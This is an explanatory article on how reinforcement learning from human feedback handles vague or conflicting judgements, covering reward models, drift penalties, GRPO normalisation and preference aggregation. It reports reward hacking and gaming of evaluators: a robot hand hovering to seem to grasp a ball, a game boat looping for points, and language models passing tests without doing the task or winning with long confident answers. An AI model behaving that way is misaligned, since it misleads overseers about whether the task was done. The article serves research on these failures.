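# Under-specified human feedback and reward misspecification in machine learning

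## How learners are trained on human judgement, and what can be vague about it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge what an AI system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system to earn better judgements. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can define success in code, such as answering a question helpfully. The judgements are often vague, so they can also fit behaviour that nobody wanted.

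Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game players by showing people two short video clips at a time and asking which was better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of what can go wrong, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand instead hovered between the camera and the ball, so that on the screen it seemed to be holding it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that the raters were watching flat pictures of a three-dimensional scene and could not tell the difference. Their approval therefore fitted both grasping and hovering, and the hand learned to hover. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene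 to help raters judge depth. More verdicts on the old pictures would have helped little, because the two behaviours looked alike in them.

Feedback like this is under-specified, meaning it does not settle which of several behaviours or goals the people giving it want. The intended target is what they do want, whether or not they can put it into words.

Learning from human verdicts was a response to an older problem. Researchers used to write the reward function (the rule that gives each behaviour a number for the learner to maximise) by hand, and learners kept finding behaviour that scored well without doing what the researchers intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. Instead, the boat circled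 in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 such examples, which they attributed to mistakes in specifying the task rather than flaws in the learning algorithm. Researchers hoped to replace the hand-written rule with people's reactions, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have kept the boat from circling. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned this idea into a research programme. They proposed learning the reward from the user's feedback and training the learner on that reward, which should eliminate the whole class of failures. They assumed that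 a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

The robot hand, which predates that programme by a year, casts some doubt on the second assumption, because a grasp that is easy to judge up close can be hard to judge from a flat picture. Leike and colleagues acknowledged the danger that learners would exploit errors in a learned reward, calling it "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They considered only one learner and one user, and did not address whose preferences should count when people disagree.

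### From a verdict to a change in behaviour

The same steps are now used to train language models. One example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with a model that predicts text and trained it on about 13,000 prompts to imitate answers written by people. This produced a starting policy. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing what to do; for a language model, it is the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.

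The policy then produced several answers to each prompt, and a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, which are judgements of which of two outputs is better, so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

Next comes the reward model, a second model trained on these comparisons to predict how people would rate a new output. To get from "A is better than B" to a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

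$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it, $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the scores the reward model gives them, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $A$. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. If $A$ scores one point higher than $B$, raters should choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

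Adding the same constant to every score in this formula doesn't change its predictions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Comparisons therefore determine only how far apart the answers' scores are, not how good each answer is. The formula also gives each answer a single score, regardless of who rated it or what standard they used.

Data collection also removes much of the raters' doubt before the reward model is trained. Christiano and colleagues let raters press "tie" or "can't tell". They stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "can't tell" cases, and for the Atari games they asked raters to use that button as little as possible. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what a prompt's writer meant and to skip tasks that were very unclear. These rules are sensible for collecting clean data, but they leave the reward model with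 no information about which questions people found unanswerable.

Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient method updates the policy. The update makes answers more probable if they scored above the policy's average and less probable if they scored below it, in proportion to the gap. If four sampled answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so the update raises the probability of the best answer, lowers that of the worst, and leaves the other two roughly unchanged. No person takes part in this step. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and in the robot and game experiments people had judged less than one percent of what the learner did. Most of the training signal is therefore the reward model's extrapolation from a small sample of human judgements.

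Extrapolation gets worse as the policy moves away from the behaviour that people compared. One answer is to keep asking. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the learner playing Pong sometimes avoided losing points without ever trying to score, and the volleys went on and on; the reward model had captured only part of the game. For language models the usual precaution is a penalty for straying far from the starting model. The training objective is then

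$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \, r(x,y) \; - \; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\max_{\pi}$ means "choose the policy that makes what follows as large as possible". $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts $x$ drawn from a collection $D$ and answers $y$ drawn from the policy. $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\beta$ is a number that sets how heavily drift counts. If an answer has gone from a probability of 1 percent to 10 percent, the penalty on it is $\beta \times \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over answers, the penalty term is the Kullback-Leibler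 (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

Lambert reports that most implementations of training from human feedback still use this penalty in 2026, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, whose developers left it out. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a policy that stays close to that point can still drift steadily toward the wrong behaviour.

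### Graders other than people

People now supply only part of the reward. For mathematics and programming, developers check the final answer or run the code against tests. For much else, they ask another language model to act as judge. Lambert says this costs less than a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a person's. An AI judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading outputs. In one of Lambert's examples, the request is for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric requires exactly five, which anyone can count, but also "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which brings back most of the old vagueness.

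Someone still has to decide what the tests check and what the rubric lists, and those choices can be as incomplete as any rater's judgement. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. If that is right, switching from human to AI judges replaces scattered mistakes with consistent ones, which a learner can exploit far more easily.

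### Four problems that are easy to confuse

Random error is the mildest problem with human feedback. It occurs when a rater who knows what they want gets tired, hurries or presses the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their reward model by assuming that one response in ten was random. Such errors cancel out over many judgements, provided that raters don't all make the same mistake. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement in real data is random error. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't separate slips from differences of taste or different readings of the prompt.

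Feedback can be under-specified even when raters are careful and make no mistakes. The raters watching the robot hand may have reported exactly what they saw. In the terms of Casper and colleagues, whether the behaviour was desirable depended partly on things the raters could not see, so no reward model fitted to their labels could have recovered it. InstructGPT's contractors had a milder version of this problem. They had not written the prompts they were judging, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could interpret a prompt differently from the person who wrote it. Hiring more contractors would have given a more precise estimate of how contractors interpreted a prompt, without establishing what its writer meant.

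Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward used in training and the intended target. It can occur without human feedback. The CoastRunners score was misspecified from the start because the developers rewarded points, a measurable proxy, instead of finishing the race, which was what they wanted. Under-specified feedback can also lead to a misspecified reward, but not always, since a reward model may happen to fill the gaps as its developers would have wanted. Reward hacking occurs when the learner finds behaviour that scores well on a misspecified reward but fails the intended target. Krakovna and colleagues give both the CoastRunners boat and the robot hand as examples. The two cases look alike, but the boat's mismatch came from the choice of score and could have been fixed by choosing a better one. The robot hand's mismatch arose because the raters could not see enough, so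 fixing it required giving them a better view.

Finally, a learner can acquire the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a learner is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, as intended, and every exit in training is green. If it learns to head for green things instead, it will get full reward until it meets a maze with a red exit. The judgements were accurate and the reward matched the target, so improving them would not have helped, but training on more varied mazes might have. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for cases where a learner's behaviour appears to pursue something other than the reward it received. Most of the causes they list are more ordinary, such as rewards that come too rarely or too little exploration during training.

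### Three ways a vague judgement can fail

A vague judgement may give the learner almost no direction. If raters can't tell two outputs apart, the reward model gives them nearly equal scores, so no output scores far above the average and the policy gradient shrinks toward zero. This may have happened in the original experiments by Christiano and colleagues. With real human raters, their learner never got past the first level of the game Qbert, and they suggest that the short clips may have been too confusing to evaluate. But in their tests with simulated raters, ties still carried useful information as long as they were not too common.

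Human judgements may also combine incompatible standards. If half the raters want short answers and half want thorough ones, their strong but opposite opinions become indistinguishable from indifference. When a tie is stored as half a vote each way, one verdict for the short answer and one for the long answer affect the reward model exactly as two ties would. With a 60–40 split, the formula gives the majority's answer a lead of about 0.4 points, just as it would if every rater had leaned slightly that way, and the policy then moves toward that answer for everybody. This happens because of hidden context, meaning anything that influenced a judgement but is not given to the reward model. It need not involve different people. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the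 same person could properly give opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers.

In the remaining case, which includes the robot hand, human judgement clearly favours a stand-in for the intended goal. This case is the hardest to notice because raters can agree with each other, the reward model can fit their verdicts well, and the score can climb throughout training. In the original method, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the clips on which those models disagreed most. This safeguard would not necessarily have caught the problem, because models fitted to the same misleading pictures can all agree. With language models, the stand-in is often the style of an answer. Lambert mentions long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Current models also hack rewards that involve no human rater, by passing tests without doing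 the task.

When raters have no firm view on the substance of two answers, any small habit in their choices, such as a slight preference for longer answers, accounts for most of the difference in score. Many training methods, including the one Christiano and colleagues used, then rescale rewards to a standard spread, which enlarges small differences. A slight, accidental preference can therefore influence the learner about as strongly as a real one.

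Several kinds of evidence, discussed in turn below, help show how often each of these happens. Mathematical results hold for every learner that meets their assumptions, but do not show how closely real training meets them. Experimenters who fix the true goal in advance can measure how far a learner ends up from it, though usually on small tasks or with simulated raters. Studies of the people who give feedback can show whether they hold stable opinions and share standards, but not what a learner would learn from their answers. Observation of deployed models covers the systems people use, but outsiders seldom know enough about the training to trace a behaviour to its cause. Trials of remedies, discussed last, are also evidence about causes, since a fault that goes away when only the feedback changes probably came from the feedback.

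## What theory says about judgements too weak to move the learner

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in scores shows how small the gap between two answers becomes when raters split almost evenly:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $A$, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The gap is 0 at 50 percent agreement, 0.20 at 55 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent. A small gap is also hard to measure. With 100 judgements of a single pair, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 0.20 in either direction, which is as large as the gap at 55 percent.

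The gap reflects how predictably people choose, which can differ from how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer an answer without a clumsy opening sentence, but only 55 percent prefer one without a wrong drug dose, because few of them know the right dose. The clumsy sentence then lowers an answer's score by 2.20 points and the wrong dose lowers it by only 0.20. The gap is also near zero when raters don't care either way, or when they split into two opposed camps of equal size. If people really are indifferent, a small gap is accurate and the learner can ignore it without harm. Ignoring it is a problem in cases like the drug dose, where the learner gets only a faint signal about something people want.

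### Why small differences stall learning

For a single prompt $x$, the average reward is $V(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. Training changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises $V$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla V$. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient is an average over the policy's own answers:

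$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ likelier. Probabilities always add up to 1, so these directions average to zero, and subtracting the same number from every reward changes nothing. Subtracting the mean reward $\bar r$ gives

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, (r(x,y) - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big], \qquad \|\nabla V\| \le C\,\sigma$$

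where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $\|\nabla V\|$ is the length of the gradient, and $C$ is the greatest length that any of the directions can have. The spread of the rewards therefore caps the size of the update.

The simplest case has two answers, $A$ and $B$, and one parameter, the log-odds of choosing $A$. If the policy chooses $A$ with probability $q$ and the gap in reward is $d$, the gradient is $q(1-q)d$. When the policy gives both answers equally often, the gradient is 0.05 if 55 percent of raters prefer $A$ and 0.55 if 90 percent do. But if the policy gives $A$ only once in a thousand tries, the gradient is 0.002 even with 90 percent agreement. A clear preference for an answer the policy rarely gives is therefore a weaker training signal than a marginal preference between two common answers.

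Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this kind for language models, with $\sigma^{2/3}$ in place of $\sigma$. The bound also covers PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, at the start of each round. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients, but it does so for a whole batch of prompts at once, so a prompt with flat rewards still contributes little next to the others. Training by imitation doesn't have this weakness, because its gradient depends on how improbable the demonstrated answer is under the policy. This is one reason for the common practice of starting with demonstrations, and Razin and colleagues found that a brief phase of imitation was often enough.

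### How slow, and for which learner

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that learning will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly once training is under way. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out. Their central quantity is the reward variance, $\sigma^2$, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by some fixed amount $\gamma$. Their first theorem puts a floor under it:

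$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; c \cdot \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma_0^2(x)\big] \Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $\sigma_0^2(x)$ is the reward variance on prompt $x$ under the starting policy, and the average is over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the penalty for drift, the length of the answers and how sharply the network's outputs respond to its parameters. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, the minimum time rises tenfold, and the actual time may rise by more. The bound applies to improvement on any reward, including the one people intend. It holds because low variance flattens the objective's curvature as well as its slope, so the gradient can't grow rapidly. In principle, the network's outputs could become more sensitive to its parameters during training and weaken the bound, but experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest that this doesn't make up for low variance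 in practice.

Developers usually test reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank in the right order. The second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. For any $T$, the proof constructs a reward model that ranks every answer correctly but keeps all scores within a range narrower than $1/T$, so training time grows at least in proportion to $T$. The proof also constructs a reward model that gives one good answer a high score and ranks all the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, this second model ranks at most 0.2 percent of pairs correctly. Yet if the penalty for drift is small enough, it produces the desired improvement in a time proportional to $1/\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy's probability of giving the good answer.

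The inaccurate model does well in this construction because the one answer it favours happens to be good. If it had favoured a bad answer, the policy would have moved toward that answer just as quickly. Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accuracy is unimportant. Less accurate reward models are usually more vulnerable to reward hacking in long training runs, and the theorem describes the early stage, when speed matters more.

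According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose two answers are equally useful, and one reward model rewards only the first while another rewards only the second. A policy that already gives the first answer fairly often will learn quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true of a policy that already gives the second answer fairly often, even if both policies start out equally good. A single ranking of reward models therefore can't show which one will work best for a given learner.

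All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The second and third also simplify the policy to a tabular one, in which every complete answer has its own adjustable number, so making one answer more likely does not make similar answers more likely. Sampling probably makes flat rewards more harmful, because the noise it adds can be larger than a gradient close to zero.

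The stalling also comes from gradient training rather than from weak judgements themselves. Best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, however close together its scores are.

### Dividing by the spread

One remedy is to enlarge the differences between rewards, though this adds no information about what people want. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such scaling did not change their results. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a more selective adjustment that uses the existing scores and the policy's probabilities to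 calculate new rewards with a larger variance.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, builds a form of rescaling into every step. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm turns their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into advantages, the numbers that set how hard the update pushes each answer up or down:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

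Here std is the group's standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update. If four answers score 0.500, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.500, the mean is 0.500 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so without $\epsilon$ the advantages are about 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 give exactly the same advantages. An $\epsilon$ of one millionth, a common default, hardly changes the advantages in either case.

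The same thing happens to gaps that come from human judgements. The table shows the advantages, with and without the division, for a group with two copies of answer $A$ and two of answer $B$.

| Raters who prefer A | Gap in reward | Advantages, mean subtracted only | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 0.04 | ±0.02 | ±1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | ±0.10 | ±1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | ±1.10 | ±1 |

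For rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong, Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, the GRPO update equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average direction of the correct answers and that of the incorrect ones. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when the answers are all correct or all incorrect, so those groups produce no update. They calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems.

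This is consistent with the table. Right-or-wrong marks are always one point apart, so their standard deviation depends only on how evenly the group splits between them. With graded scores, the standard deviation also depends on how far apart the two sides are, and dividing by it removes the effect of that distance. Another method, DAPO, discards groups whose scores are all the same, but it would keep the group whose scores differ by a thousandth.

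### What the division amplifies

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, were early critics of the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. They proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out. When one answer in a group of eight is correct, the multiplier is 66 percent of its value for an even split with the division, and 44 percent if the division is left out. However, leaving it out makes the gradients noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

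For human feedback, noise is the more serious concern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the answer's true merit plus an error. Suppose that on one prompt the true merits have a variance of 0.01 and the errors have a variance of 0.09, so nine tenths of the variance is noise. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation scales merit and error equally, so the proportion of noise stays the same. But it also gives this prompt as much influence as one on which the answers truly differ. Without the division, a prompt with a merit variance of 1 and the same errors would have about eleven times the total variance and far more influence.

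Experiments in the same paper fit this account. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division from GRPO raised the win rate from 57.0 to 61.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on a set of creative-writing prompts. A language model judged the responses, so these gains are meaningful only to the extent that its judgements are sound. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

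In image generators, the amplified errors can be visible in the pictures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, observed that reward models often give nearly the same score to similar pictures, and that training on the normalised scores made pictures unnaturally dark or oversaturated while the scores kept rising. They call this an "illusory advantage" and note that limiting the size of the updates would only slow the drift. Their method compares the pictures in pairs and uses each one's win rate as its reward. This also spreads out near-ties, since even a trivial difference can produce a winner, so it helps only if the pairwise verdicts are more reliable than the scores. Wang and colleagues argue that they are for pictures of similar quality.

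When the main reward is flat, the division can also hand control to a minor one. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is wrong, so that a small bonus for brevity decides the advantages and the algorithm rewards wrong answers for being short. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows why making the bonus smaller may not help. If all attempts fail and a bonus $s_i$ with weight $\lambda$ supplies nearly all the spread, the advantage is

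$$\hat A_i \approx \frac{\lambda (s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\, \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the bonus's mean and standard deviation, and the weight cancels. Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks, with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to the same collapse, in which agents completed at most 1 percent of their tasks. In the original setup the agents' predictions became almost perfect as their success disappeared. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of training without the bonus. No human judged these agents, but the same arithmetic applies to raters' faint preferences about style.

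There is also a serious case for the division. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) argue that it adapts the step size. Where rewards vary little, the objective curves little, so a longer step is safe. They prove that under mild conditions GRPO converges faster with the division than without it, although they found no statistically significant difference between the two in models with 7 billion parameters. Their experiments used mathematics problems, which have definite answers. The proof concerns how fast training raises the reward it is given, which may or may not track what people want.

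### Slow learning and wrong learning

A nearly flat reward signal slows learning but does not, by itself, misdirect it. If the reward model scores the better answer only slightly higher, the gradient still points toward that answer. A policy that has barely changed keeps its initial behaviour, which may be bad but was not caused by the feedback.

The penalty for drift complicates this, because it limits how far the policy moves as well as how fast. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of $A$ against $B$ by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the gap and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. When gaps are small compared with $\beta$, the total gain in average reward is about $\sigma^2/\beta$, and *Learning from Failures* (2026) found gains that followed this ratio in tests on small policies. When the penalty is light, a weak preference can dominate the policy even without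 any rescaling, if training runs long enough. Starting from even odds, with the 55 percent split and a $\beta$ of 0.05, the best policy gives the slightly preferred answer about 98 percent of the time. With a $\beta$ of 1, it gives that answer 55 percent of the time, matching the raters.

Rescaling speeds up the policy's learning, but it can't correct a mistaken ranking within a group. As *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the normalised advantage always rises with the original score, so if the reward model has missed some quality, the advantages miss it too. Rescaling doesn't repair other faults in the estimates either. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that it changes the size of the bias caused by leaving out unanimous groups but doesn't remove it.

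Dividing rewards by each group's spread can even reverse the direction of learning across groups. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that this division makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain events. Suppose an event happens 80 percent of the time, and a model's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Raising a forecast from 80 to 81 percent gains about 0.012 when the event happens and loses about 0.05 when it doesn't. Because the event usually happens, the gains and losses roughly cancel over many groups, and the forecasts stay near 80 percent. But all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so dividing by the group's spread makes the gain and the loss equally large. The higher forecast then scores better in four groups out of five, and the model's forecasts move toward certainty.

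Human preferences could be distorted in the same way. Suppose raters lean 55 to 45 toward a chatty style on four prompts out of five, and 90 to 10 against it on the fifth. In log-odds, the gaps add up to 0.80 in favour and 2.20 against, so a policy that uses both styles equally often should become less chatty. After the division, every prompt counts the same, so the policy becomes chattier.

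## What theory says about raters who use different standards

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, so it treats a pool of raters as one person whose choices vary at random. If 20 percent of raters choose an answer, the formula fits a person who would choose it one time in five. But the real raters may each be consistent, and four fifths of them may be mildly against the answer while one fifth badly need it.

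### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave a formal account of what goes missing. They write the value of an option as $u(a,z)$. Here $a$ is what the reward model sees, namely the prompt and the answer, and $z$ is the hidden context, which is anything else that affects the judgement. In their model, a rater always picks the option worth more in context $z$ and picks at random if the two are worth the same:

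$$O(a,b,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(a,z) > u(b,z) \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } u(a,z) = u(b,z) \\ 0 & \text{if } u(a,z) < u(b,z) \end{cases} \qquad\quad p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[O(a,b,z)\big]$$

$O(a,b,z)$ is the chance that the rater picks $a$ over $b$ in context $z$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of all comparisons between the two that $a$ wins. The reward model learns only from $p(a,b)$, which mixes all the contexts.

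In a pool of raters with different tastes, $z$ is the identity of the rater. It can also be the instruction the raters were given. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, has one part in which raters chose the more helpful answer and another in which they chose the less harmful one. A developer who merges the two parts hides which question the raters were answering. One person's standards can also shift, and $z$ might then be the day of the week or a passing error that makes the person overrate an option. In the extreme case, the rater has no stable view. Hidden context is defined so broadly that, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, developers nearly always train reward models with some of it.

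### Ranking by win rate

A natural way to combine the contexts is to score each option by its average value, $\bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a technical reason for choosing an average. Comparisons determine each group's scores only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to one group's scores can change the result of a rule such as "maximise the score of the worst-off group", but it doesn't change how a weighted average ranks the options.

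Ordinary reward-model training does not produce this average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that measures the average chance of beating the other options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $n$ is the number of options and the sum counts $a$ against itself as a tie. The proof is short. Training settles when small changes to the scores no longer improve the fit, and this requires each option's predicted wins to equal its actual wins:

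$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))}} \;=\; \sum_b p(a,b) \;=\; n \cdot BC(a)$$

Here $\hat u(a)$ is the learned score. The left side rises with $\hat u(a)$, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats this as one of several cases in which a training objective works as a voting rule, even when its designers meant to stay neutral about whose preferences count.

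Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they would rather see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or other content. Most customers come from richer families and prefer the other content. Suppose that 80 percent of customers value the grant information at 0 and the other content at 1, while the remaining 20 percent value them at 10 and 1. The grant information is then worth 2 on average and the other content is worth 1. But the grant information wins only 20 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points lower ($\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$). The gap in scores would be the same if the grant information were worth 1,000 to the poorer customers.

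Training the policy can make this worse when the penalty for drift is small. The best policy gives the grant information in only about one in a million answers if the starting odds are even and $\beta$ is 0.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a more general form of this pattern, in which stronger optimisation amplifies majority views already in the reward.

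When raters' choices vary, they reveal a little about how strongly the raters hold their preferences. If each user chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own values, richer users would pick the grant information 27 percent of the time and poorer users almost always. The grant information would then win 42 percent of comparisons and still come second, but by only 0.34 points.

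The Borda count can rank an option first even when a majority prefers another option with a higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option A is worth 10 to 60 percent of raters and 0 to the rest. Option B is worth 3 to 90 percent and 1 to the rest, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 90 to 10, so B's average win rate is 65 percent, against 60 percent for A. A reward model that follows the Borda count therefore ranks B first.

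B leads because the comparisons include a weak competitor, C. If C made up less than a quarter of the answers that raters compared, A would come first, even if everyone's preferences stayed the same. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the answers to estimate how much different groups valued each option. For 20 percent of the questions, they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons. In half of those cases, shifting less than 23 percent of the appearances from some options to others was enough. More data would not help, because the ranking depends on the mix of options even with unlimited comparisons.

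The Borda count can also favour options that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the reverse preference, and the last third value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest win rate.

Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. In the three-option example, supporters of A could help it by voting for C over B, even if they prefer B. If slightly more than a tenth of all raters switched their votes this way, B's average win rate would fall below 60 percent and A would win.

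### Indifference and conflict

When raters split evenly between two options, their comparisons may not reveal which is better on average. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone, while option B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. B is better on average, but the vote is 50–50. If B were worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, it would be worse on average and the vote would still be 50–50. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

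Universal indifference produces the same vote, but a conflict may call for different answers to different people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which extra questions would separate the possibilities. Their results for an even split come down to three pure cases:

| What produces the 50–50 vote | Two different raters disagree | The same rater disagrees with an earlier answer | Raters who decline to choose, if allowed |
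|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses on a passing impulse | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm, opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers can identify the opposed camps by asking the same rater twice, and a lack of preference by letting raters decline to choose. Real data may contain all three, so developers need to do both.

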